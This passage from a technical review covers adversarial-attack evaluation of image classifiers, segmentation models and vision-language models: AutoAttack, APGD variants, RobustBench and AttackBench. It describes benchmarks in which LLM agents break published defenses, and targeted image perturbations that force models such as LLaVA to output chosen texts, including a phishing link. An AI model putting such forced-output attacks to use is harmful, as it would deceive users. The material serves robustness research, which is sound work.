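Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study of thirteen defenses is the strongest evidence against relying on any fixed sequence of attacks. Some of their attack strategies worked on more than one defense, but none would have worked on all thirteen. They also noted that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several of the models, some of which had almost no accuracy left under the study's attacks.

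Even a strong fixed test can overestimate robustness, because it targets the weaknesses of defenses its designers knew, and a new defense can have a different one. Researchers may also, deliberately or not, keep the variants of a defense that do well on the test and discard the others, and some of those variants will do well because they disrupt the attacks. Such selection would favor accidents like Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser, which was trained with a tiny learning rate.

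But the same study also shows the risk of relying on researchers' adaptive attacks against their own defenses. Researchers who have spent a year on a defense are not ideally placed to break it, and their attacks had missed the weaknesses of these defenses.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not a definitive one, and Croce and colleagues later invited outside attacks on the models in their leaderboard. The fixed test is hard to replace in this role because it runs with one command and a low score is conclusive evidence that a defense is not robust. A high score only shows that the defense is worth testing with a proper adaptive attack.

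How far to trust a high score also depends on the defense. The standard sequence has an excellent record on variants of adversarial training with deterministic, differentiable networks. If a defense adds noise, transforms the input, or changes the activation functions, a high score is little evidence of robustness until someone has attacked that component specifically.

### Automating the adaptive attack

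Designing adaptive attacks takes skill and time, so researchers have tried to automate it. A 2021 tool called Adaptive AutoAttack builds an attack for each defense by combining existing attacks, loss functions and ways to bypass layers that hinder attacks. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it was about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger. Ye Liu and colleagues' method has nearly the same name but is a different attack, which abandons hard images.

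This somewhat weakens the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since the right combination of known parts was enough on those 10 defenses. However, the tool could not create missing parts, and its developers thought discovering truly new attacks was too creative a task to automate at the time.

Language models offered a way past that limit, because they can read a defense's description and write new code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests how well they do this. An agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that fool the defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 papers to find the benchmark's 51 implementations of real defenses. They could not get most of the code they tried to run within a few hours of work. The benchmark also has 24 defenses from a self-study course that rewrote published methods to be easy to analyze.

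An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but 13% of the real defenses. The best agent on the real defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The exercises and the real defenses rely on similar ideas, so much of the difference probably comes from the real defenses' untidy code. Giving the agent a published paper describing a successful attack on the defense hardly improved its success, which suggests that these models struggled more with carrying out an attack than with choosing one.

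Some of the implementations in this benchmark are simplified or use poorly chosen settings, so breaking one doesn't always mean breaking the original defense. Gradient-free attacks also succeed against many of the defenses, so an agent can sometimes break one without understanding how it works.

The scores rose within months. In the later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises, barely more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 75%, so the progress was mainly on the real defenses.

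These figures all come from models from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date. The closest evidence from 2026 is *Claudini*, in which agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that beat more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining ideas from them. Many adaptive attacks on image defenses also recombine known techniques, so there is good reason to expect current agents to do much better than 37%. Giving an agent the defense's code and a compute budget is now a sensible step for evaluators between running AutoAttack and asking an expert.

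## Auto-PGD for other norms, tasks and models

Croce and Hein designed APGD to attack classifiers that give each image one label, using perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Other norms need a different step direction and projection, and for ℓ1 Croce and Hein also replaced the step-size rule. Other kinds of output, such as captions or maps of labels, need a new loss and a new definition of success because they can be partly wrong.

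### The ℓ1 norm and the limits on pixel values

The usual ℓ1 radius on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to move 12 of an image's 3,072 values across their full range. Earlier PGD attacks for this norm projected each point onto the ℓ1 ball (all points within the radius, whether or not they are valid images) and then clipped every value to between 0 and 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that this shortcut leaves part of the allowed perturbation unused.

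Suppose an image has three values, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the radius is 0.9, and a gradient step proposes changes of +0.8, +0.6 and −0.4:

| | First value | Second value | Third value | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Projected onto the ℓ1 ball | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Then clipped | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Exact projection | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

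The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount, here 0.3, from the size of every change. The first value is left with a change of +0.5 but has room for only +0.1, so clipping throws away 0.4 of the budget. The exact projection takes the room into account from the start. If aᵢ is the size of the proposed change to value i and rᵢ is the room it has in that direction, the size of the final change is

max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, rᵢ))

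with λ chosen so that all the changes add up to ε, or set to 0 if they already fit. In the example, λ is 0.1. The total falls in straight segments as λ rises, so the algorithm sorts the points where the slope changes and solves for λ in the right segment. This takes about as long as an ordinary ℓ1 projection.

Croce and Hein proved that the shortcut never ends farther from the original image than the exact projection, and usually ends closer. In their simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, the shortcut ended far inside the ball, so an attack that uses it can hardly reach the outer part of the allowed set. The shortcut is exact in ℓ∞ because the radius and the pixel limits both apply to each value separately. It is inexact in ℓ2, but the pixel limits matter much less there because the usual radius of 0.5 is so small.

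### How many values each step should change

The best ℓ1 step for a given gradient moves the value with the largest gradient as far as the pixel limits allow, then the value with the next-largest gradient, and so on until it has used the whole radius. Without the limits, it would use the whole radius on the first value. If the gradient in the example is (3, 2, −1), the step raises the first value by 0.1 and the second by 0.6, then lowers the third by the remaining 0.2. In an image with uniformly random values, each value can move by 0.5 on average, so a radius of 12 is enough to change about 24 of them. Croce and Hein calculated an expected number of 24.67.

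An attack that changed only 25 values at a time would make slow progress in 100 iterations. ℓ1-APGD therefore starts by changing a fifth of all values, or 614 on CIFAR-10, by equal amounts in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then changes fewer values in later steps. An earlier attack, SLIDE, always changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients, but the best percentage differs between models.

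The original APGD uses the trend of the loss to decide whether to halve its step size. ℓ1-APGD instead uses the number of values that differ between the original image and the best point so far. After every 4% of the iteration budget, it divides this count by 1.5 to get the number of values that each step will change. If the new number is at least 95% of the previous one, the best point is no longer getting much sparser, and ℓ1-APGD divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it resets the step size to its starting value, ε, and returns to the best point.

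For example, suppose each step changes 600 values and the best point differs from the original in 720. The number changed per step becomes 480, which is 80% of 600, so the step size goes back to 12 and the search restarts from the best point. Four iterations later, in a 100-iteration run, the best point differs from the original in 700 values. The number changed per step becomes 467, which is 97% of 480, so the step size falls to 8 and the search continues from where it is. Six such cuts in a row would bring the step size from 12 to its minimum of 1.2.

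The count is informative because the exact projection resets any change smaller than λ to zero. The loss still determines which point is best, but it no longer directly controls the step size. Unlike in the original APGD, the step can also grow again, and the attack returns to the best point with the longest step instead of a newly shortened one.

The full version also shrinks the radius during the run. It spends 30% of its iterations at 3ε, 30% at 2ε and 40% at ε, and projects the result of each stage into the next, smaller set. The highest losses tend to lie on edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to reach from inside it but are in the interior of a larger ball. Only the last stage produces valid adversarial examples.

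### How well the ℓ1 version works

Croce and Hein combined ℓ1-APGD with ℓ1 versions of FAB-T and Square Attack to make ℓ1-AutoAttack. The APGD component runs five times for 100 iterations with cross-entropy and five times with the targeted DLR loss. They tested 12 CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images each. In the table, SLIDE, B&B and ℓ1-APGD with cross-entropy each use about 100 iterations. B&B starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary. In the last column, an image counts as broken if any of five rival attacks with larger budgets broke it.

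| Model | SLIDE | B&B | ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1-AutoAttack | Five rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ℓ1-APGD | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| Maini (MSD) | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| Engstrom, trained for ℓ2 | 35.1% | 36.8% | 30.2% | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| Carmon | 19.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Xiao | 33.3% | 72.6% | 41.4% | 16.9% | 20.2% |

ℓ1-APGD was the strongest attack at the small budget on every model except Xiao and colleagues' discontinuous one, where Square Attack did much better. ℓ1-AutoAttack matched or beat the five rivals together on 8 of the 12 models, with less than half of their total budget, and was never more than 0.7 points behind. Its two APGD parts alone came within 0.3 points of the full sequence, again except on Xiao and colleagues' model, where they fell 10 points short.

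The first row shows a model that Croce and Hein trained adversarially with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD. Earlier attempts at ℓ1 adversarial training with ordinary PGD had mostly failed, but this model was about 8 points more robust than the next best. It is also one of the few models on which competing attacks did better than ℓ1-AutoAttack, probably because it had adapted slightly to the attack it was trained on. Evaluations of models trained with APGD should therefore include at least one attack of a different kind.

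ℓ1-APGD is the closest thing to a standard attack for its norm, and its code is in the AutoAttack repository.

### Segmentation: one loss for many pixels

A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, sky or person, so an attacker has to change more than 100,000 predictions with one altered image. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why the obvious loss, the sum of the cross-entropies of all the pixels, works badly. A pixel's cross-entropy gradient gets larger as the model becomes more wrong about it, so pixels that are already misclassified dominate the direction of the next step.

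They propose two remedies. Masked cross-entropy leaves out every pixel that the model currently misclassifies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct label has an upper limit, and its gradient vanishes as the correct class's probability approaches zero. We can compare the losses by how strongly each pushes down a pixel's correct logit:

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
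|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (pixel still right) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 (still right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
| 0.05 (already wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 0.001 (already wrong) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.003 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, a misclassified pixel has up to ten times the influence of a confidently correct one. Masking misclassified pixels removes their influence, but it also makes the loss jump whenever a pixel switches between correct and incorrect classification, and masked pixels can drift back to the correct label. The Jensen–Shannon loss is smooth and puts the most weight on pixels near the decision boundary.

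The usual quality measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is also hard to attack directly. A class's IoU is the number of pixels correctly given that label, divided by the number that carry it in either the prediction or the true map. The mean over classes uses pixel counts from the whole test set, so an attack cannot optimize it one image at a time. Croce and colleagues use the fact that a class's IoU is never higher than the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly. Their third loss aims to lower this limit by weighting each pixel in the masked cross-entropy by one over its class's pixel count in the training data, so that small classes count as much as large ones.

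They keep APGD as the optimizer but again shrink the radius, running 90 iterations at 2ε, 90 at 1.5ε and 120 at ε. Attacks at a constant radius sometimes got stuck even though a larger radius brought accuracy to zero, which suggested that the problem was the search rather than the gradients. With the same total of 300 iterations, shrinking the radius nearly always worked better than either a single run or three restarts of 100 iterations at a constant radius.

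Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) makes one such run with each of the three losses. For pixel accuracy, it keeps the most damaging result for each image. The worst mIoU depends on the combination of results across all images, so SEA searches for it greedily. It starts with the results of the best single attack for every image, then goes through the images in random order and switches to another attack's result whenever that lowers the mIoU. The search settles after 5 to 10 rounds.

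The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU for an adversarially trained model on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. SegPGD is an earlier attack that also used 300 iterations.

| Radius | SegPGD | Best of the three new attacks on each measure | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7%, 64.8% | 88.7%, 64.9% | 88.6%, 64.9% |
| 8/255 | 74.2%, 41.4% | 73.9%, 38.4% | 71.7%, 34.6% |
| 12/255 | 45.3%, 15.8% | 31.5%, 6.7% | 28.1%, 5.5% |

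SEA uses three times as many iterations as SegPGD, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The new attacks are no stronger than SegPGD at the smallest radius but much stronger at the largest, partly because of shrinking the radius during the attack. Under SEA, an earlier adversarially trained model, DDC-AT, had an accuracy of 0.2% at a radius of only 2/255.

SEA has no gradient-free attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients. Other researchers have used it only as one test among several. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) runs it alongside attacks that look for the smallest successful change. That study describes SEA as four attacks, with a balanced cross-entropy and a masked spherical loss in addition to masked cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon. Two results labeled SEA may therefore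 come from different sets of losses, so researchers should list the losses they used.

### CLIP as a classifier

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns images and texts into vectors so that the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. The similarity scores serve as logits, so APGD can attack CLIP without any changes.

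Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, ran APGD with cross-entropy and then with the targeted DLR loss, as in AutoAttack, on 1,000 images per dataset. They used only cross-entropy on a dataset with two classes, where DLR is undefined. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0% at radius 2/255. They trained FARE, their version of CLIP, to keep its vector for an altered image close to the original CLIP's vector for the unaltered image. FARE's accuracy was 52.4% at radius 2/255 and 33.3% at 4/255. This evaluation is close to a standard one, but it omits Square Attack and covers only part of each test set.

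### Spoiling a caption or forcing a text

Vision-language models such as OpenFlamingo and LLaVA pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, adapted APGD to them with the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₗ | earlier tokens of y, image, prompt)

where the sum runs over the tokens, or word pieces, of a text y. An untargeted attack takes a correct caption as y and raises this loss, which makes the caption less likely. A targeted attack takes a text of the attacker's choice and lowers the loss. They kept APGD's adaptive step but started it at ε instead of 2ε, because they had seen that this made the attack stronger.

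A caption can be partly right, so the untargeted attack needs a score in place of robust accuracy. CIDEr measures how well a caption's phrases match those that people wrote for the same image. It starts at 0 and can exceed 100, and randomly shuffled human captions score about 3. A targeted attack succeeds only if the exact target text appears in the output. This is a much stricter condition than in APGD-T, where any error counts. The table shows results for OpenFlamingo on 100 images at a radius of only 1/255:

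| APGD iterations | CIDEr, untargeted | Success rate, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

A hundred iterations ruin most captions but rarely make the model output a chosen text. Longer targets are also harder to force. With 500 iterations and perturbations of up to 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein forced "Please reset your password" on 52% of images and a longer sentence about vaccine side effects on 4%. At 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 84%.

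The untargeted attack can make one correct caption unlikely without stopping the model from writing another. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that attacks each of the five human captions in turn, with 100 iterations per run and half precision to save time. The pipeline drops an image once its CIDEr score is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. Each remaining image gets a final run in single precision, starting from the most damaging change so far. For question answering, the pipeline attacks the five most common human answers, then runs targeted attacks toward the answers "Maybe" and "Word", which are almost always wrong.

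On 200 COCO images at radius 4/255, OpenFlamingo with the FARE encoder had a CIDEr score of 55.6 under the older attack. The pipeline reduced the score to 21.7 and took 40 minutes on average instead of about five hours. Using only the older attack would have overstated the model's performance under attack by more than a factor of two.

For targeted attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 iterations, which take about two hours per image on an A100 GPU. They tried to make the model output each of six texts, including a phishing link, using 25 images per text. LLaVA with the original CLIP produced the exact text every time, even at 2/255. With only 500 iterations, the success rate at that radius was 59.3%, so a short run would have made an undefended model look partly robust. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts succeeded at either radius. The true success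 rate of this attack could be as high as about 2%, and a stronger attack might do better.

These attacks need the model's weights, but the altered images also work on other models that share the encoder. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 25.5. When LLaVA used a robust encoder, the same images had almost no effect.

### How newer vision-language models fare

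The pipeline has since become a shared protocol for this line of research. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used it on versions of LLaVA with several newer image encoders. They compared it with a single half-precision APGD run of 100 iterations against one caption. The scores are CIDEr at radius 8/255, averaged over two captioning datasets with 500 images each:

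| Image encoder | No attack | Single APGD run | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 |

The AdvXLCLIP encoders had adversarial training on image-text pairs from the web, and the AdvXL encoders had further adversarial training on ImageNet. The best of these models keep nearly half of their score at a radius where FARE keeps 15%. At 8/255, targeted attacks with 10,000 iterations mostly succeeded against FARE, which had withstood them at 4/255 in the 2024 tests, but mostly failed against the AdvXLCLIP-L models.

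A single APGD run gives the same ranking here but triples FARE's score. It can also make a weak defense look useful. An earlier study, which used only a single APGD run, found that changing the text prompt, for example by warning the model that the image might have been altered, made ordinary models more robust. Malik and colleagues found only a marginal benefit under the pipeline. Adding random noise to the image did help, even when the attack averaged over the noise, but they say this protection does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

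The protocol is less settled than AutoAttack. It has no gradient-free attack, and its cutoff scores come from LLaVA's performance on particular datasets. All these tests use models whose language components have about 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger multimodal models now in use.

### Object detection: a check on PGD

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) uses APGD only to check a surprising PGD result. Kang and Baek attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network whose units communicate through on-off pulses, by minimizing the sum of all detection confidences. Such attacks normally make detections disappear. But with ten steps of PGD at radius 8/255, EMS-YOLO kept 71% of its detections and nearly all of them were wrong, so a safety monitor that only counted detections would have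 missed most of the failure.

They then repeated the attack with 100 steps of APGD, keeping the adaptive step and using the detection loss. Without an attack, mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure for detectors, was 0.528.

| Attack | Detections lost | mAP | Share of mAP lost minus share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 29.0% | 0.042 | 63.0 points |
| APGD, 100 steps | 89.0% | 0.056 | 0.4 points |

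The unusual failure almost disappears with APGD. PGD with 100 steps was already close, with a difference of 5.6 points. Kang and Baek still regard the effect as a property of this type of network and deny that the ten-step attack was under-optimized. But it clearly was under-optimized for the loss they chose, which rewards removing detections, because APGD removed three times as many. The ten-step images are still dangerous, because an attacker who wants to fool a monitor can stop early.

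The stronger optimizer also left accuracy 0.014 higher, which is within the variation of up to 0.03 between runs without an attack. In any case, a lower total confidence does not necessarily mean a lower mAP. Under PGD with the CW loss instead, EMS-YOLO lost 69.1% of its detections and its mAP fell to 0.063, so the kind of failure depends on the loss as well as the optimizer.

This is one paper's check on one detector, and detection has no APGD-based standard comparable to AutoAttack. Still, when a short PGD attack produces an unusual failure, it is useful to repeat the check by running APGD with the same loss and reporting both the accuracy and the number of detections.

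## RobustBench and the ranking of defenses

Image classification has a standard test of robustness, and RobustBench did much to establish it. RobustBench started from Croce and Hein's own list of AutoAttack results and has since replaced that list.

### Why AutoAttack suited a leaderboard

Croce and colleagues describe several practical problems with earlier attempts to compare defenses. The RobustML website relied entirely on other researchers to submit attacks, and too few did. The 2017 and 2018 NeurIPS competitions had deadlines, so they covered only the defenses that existed at the time. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged results over several attacks, although a defense is only as good as its result against the strongest one. Researchers with a new attack usually tested it on the same two models, one from Mądry and colleagues and the other from the developers of TRADES. By 2021 the best and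 second-best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model were 0.03 points apart, and some attacks may already have been overfitted to those two models.

AutoAttack avoids most of this because it has no settings for a defense's authors to choose. The maintainers run the same test on every submission, independently of the authors. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers may keep private. Authors can list a result temporarily without handing over the model, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may later remove it. The test code and many of the models are public, and one function call runs the evaluation.

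In 2021 the leaderboard held 127 evaluations. Of these, 101 measured robustness to adversarial attacks: 63 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 18 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 14 for CIFAR-100 in ℓ∞ and 6 for ImageNet in ℓ∞. The other 26 measured accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur.

### The three entry rules

RobustBench excludes three kinds of model, because no automatic test works reliably on them.

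RobustBench generally requires models to have non-zero gradients. A defense that rounds each color value to one of a few levels breaks this rule, because its output doesn't change when the input changes slightly. Such a defense can be tested only with gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or with BPDA, which requires someone to choose a suitable substitute function for each defense. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone, so the rule probably excludes few competitive defenses.

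RobustBench also requires a model's output to be deterministic, because averaging gradients isn't always enough to attack a randomized model, and the robust accuracy of such a model is ambiguous. This rule is more restrictive, since it excludes randomized diffusion purifiers.

Finally, the model may not run an optimization loop when it makes a prediction, since such defenses usually need attacks designed by hand.

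Croce and colleagues restricted which models could enter so that the test would be reliable. They concede that this can bias the leaderboard, and they intend to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded models. The leaderboard therefore ranks only models that AutoAttack can be expected to handle. AutoAttack still sometimes fails on a model that the rules admit, as it did with the k-WTA model, which met all three.

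### The column for outside attacks

Each entry has two robust accuracies, one from AutoAttack and one labeled "best known", which is the lowest that any evaluation has produced. The leaderboard ranks entries by the best known accuracy. Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack with no settings to tune consistently beat it on a wide range of models with a similar amount of computation.

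On April 2, 2026, the CIFAR-10 page of RobustBench for ℓ∞ listed 98 defenses and one undefended model. The two figures differed for 16 defenses. In 11 of these cases the gap was at most 0.13 points, and the lower figure came from adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack. The other five gaps were larger:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA (Xiao) | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts, and one APGD run |
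| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD images made for the model it builds on |
| MeanSparse, on Peng's model | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson's model | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | Adaptive AutoAttack |

All five have an unusual component, such as a discontinuous activation or a nonlinear mixture of two networks. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, nobody has lowered AutoAttack's figure by more than 0.13 points. This is good evidence for the standard test, but it is somewhat one-sided, because the two figures may agree where nobody has tried hard to improve on AutoAttack.

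The MeanSparse entries show how much the second column matters. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to a trained network that removes small variations of each feature around its mean. The paper reported record AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Where the operator removes a variation it should also block the gradient, which is the kind of obstacle that BPDA gets around. The last column gives the figures that the project now lists:

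| Original model | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, now listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Liu, ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

Under AutoAttack, the MeanSparse operator seemed to add 1.0 to 2.6 points of robust accuracy, but by the listed figures it makes all four models 0.4 to 2.1 points less robust. The neural ODE follows the same pattern and is less robust than the model it builds on, which has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The leaderboard's automatic warning does not flag AutoAttack's evaluation of MeanSparse as potentially unreliable.

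The two checks for defenses with a test-time loop are therefore just as useful when someone adds a component to a robust model and measures higher robustness with AutoAttack. The first check tests the modified model on images that fool the original, and the second runs APGD while skipping the added component in the backward pass.

### The current leaders

These were the leading entries on the latest dates for which figures are available:

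| Test | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | March 2025 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | March 2025 |

The last two rows come from the model list that Croce and colleagues keep with their code. The list omits a few leaderboard entries. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed on March 31, 2025.

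Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 66.56% for the best model of March 2021 and 73.71% for the current leader, from 2024. The CIFAR-10 page had no entries from 2025 or 2026, so either nobody submitted a better model or the leaderboard has fallen behind the research.

The ImageNet list is incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. This model is not on the list, although its accuracy is more than 11 points above that of the listed leader. Finding the state of the art therefore also requires searching recent papers.

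### What a difference in score means

A higher rank does not necessarily mean a better training method. One entry from 2021 used the same method and the same 100 million synthetic images to train three networks of different sizes. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50% robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38%, and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. The 7.6-point difference between the smallest and largest networks is greater than the gap between first and tenth place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

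The leaderboard has a column for extra training data because such data gives a clear advantage, but synthetic images don't count as extra. The current leader was trained on 300 million synthetic images and is still listed as using no extra data. A fair comparison of methods therefore requires entries with the same network and similar training data, including the synthetic images mentioned in the footnotes.

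Small gaps near the top can also be due to chance. The project's ImageNet evaluations use 5,000 images, so MIMIR's lead of 0.12 points over the next model amounts to six images. If two equally robust models got different results on 5% of those images, or 250, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to about 30 images, or 0.6 points.

A single average also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely by class and was especially low for deer under ℓ∞ perturbations.

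### Are the radius and the datasets meaningful?

A more basic objection is that the test is arbitrary. The 8/255 limit has no natural basis, and few real attackers limit themselves to a small change in every pixel. A separate detector might also easily spot an attack that changes every value by up to 8 levels, but detection does not improve a defense's rank on the leaderboard.

Croce and colleagues took the radii from earlier work and, like Carlini and colleagues, treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. On the RobustBench website, they justify continuing to study it by listing other uses, including transfer learning, interpretability and more stable training of image generators. These are good reasons to study such models, but they don't show that a ranking at 8/255 measures security.

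Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained networks. Fog is an unfavorable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruptions in the collection that includes it.

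A large lead on CIFAR-10's tiny images is also a poor guide to the lead on ImageNet's larger ones. Peng's architecture beats the XCiT-L12 vision transformer by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 (71.07% to 57.58%), but by only 1.3 points on ImageNet. The comparison is rough, because Peng's two networks differ in size and the CIFAR-10 one also trained on 50 million synthetic images.

The most fundamental objection is that the test counts every change of prediction as an error, which makes sense only if the original label still fits the altered image. In a 32 × 32 pixel image, changing every value by 8 levels might sometimes hide the object or make it look like something else, in which case a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

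If the attack changes what 5% of the images show, the highest meaningful score is about 95%, and a model that scores higher is giving some images their original label even though they now show something else. Such images are likely to make up a growing share of the remaining errors as scores rise. The leading model scores 73.71% and so fails on about 26% of the images, of which these 5% would be at most a fifth.

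An evaluator can check this by showing people the altered images that fooled the model, without the originals, and asking for a label. A smaller radius would reduce the problem but make older results harder to compare. Evaluators can avoid choosing a single radius by reporting robust accuracy at several.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Carlini and colleagues' guidelines had already recommended testing several radii. The result is a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls as the radius grows. AttackBench uses such curves to judge attacks. For each image it records the smallest successful change that any attack in its collection has found, and these smallest changes together give the lowest known curve. An attack's optimality is

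(c · E − A) / (c · E − A*)

where c is clean accuracy, E is the radius at which the lowest known curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to E, and A* is the area under the lowest known curve.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known successful changes are 2, 4, 6 and 8 color levels. The attack under test finds changes of 2, 5, 6 and 8. Each area is the average of its four numbers, so A* is 5 for the smallest known changes and A is 5.25 for the attack. The optimality is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or 92%. At a radius of 4 levels, however, the attack gives a robust accuracy of 75%, although the true figure is at most 50%.

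If the most robust image needed a change of 40 levels instead of 8, and both the attack and the collection found it, the attack's optimality would rise to 99% even though it still made the same single mistake. One very robust image widens the range of radii and moves every attack's score toward 100%. Differences of a few tenths of a percent near the top of the scale can therefore be important or trivial.

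By contrast, the 20-point gap between the original APGD code and ART's version is large on this scale. AttackBench scores each attack separately and gives every attack the same number of queries, so it cannot show which attacks work well together.

### A version of APGD that looks for the smallest change

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built combinations of attacks to trace the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation radius. AutoAttack is slow at this because it tests one radius at a time. An attack that finds the smallest successful change for each image gives the whole curve in one run, because that change also counts as a success at every larger radius.

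They therefore adapted APGD to search for the smallest change. It keeps the projected gradient steps but gives each image its own radius, which changes during the run:

1. The attack estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient, much as FAB does, and uses it as the first radius.
2. If a step produces a misclassification, the radius shrinks toward the size of the smallest successful change so far. If not, the radius grows.
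3. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and the radius itself changes by smaller amounts as the run goes on.
4. At each checkpoint, the attack can halve its step and return to the best adversarial example.

Ordinary APGD returns to the point with the highest loss, while this variant returns to the adversarial example closest to the original image. Its ℓ1 version keeps the sparse steps, exact projection and sparsity-based checkpoints of ℓ1-APGD.

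### Dividing the queries

Scionis and colleagues combined this attack with six others that also look for the smallest change, though not every attack supports every norm. Most could restart from up to five random points, and all could target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Each run had a limit of 1,000 queries.

A greedy algorithm then allocated a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the possible runs. It started with no queries allocated and, at each step, gave more queries to the run where they would raise average optimality the most per extra query. If 300 more queries for one run would add 0.6 points and 100 more for another would add 0.3, it would choose the second, which gains 0.003 points per query rather than 0.002.

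The algorithm learned its division on 17 models, and 13 others served as the test. The models came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. With 12,000 queries, it made these choices:

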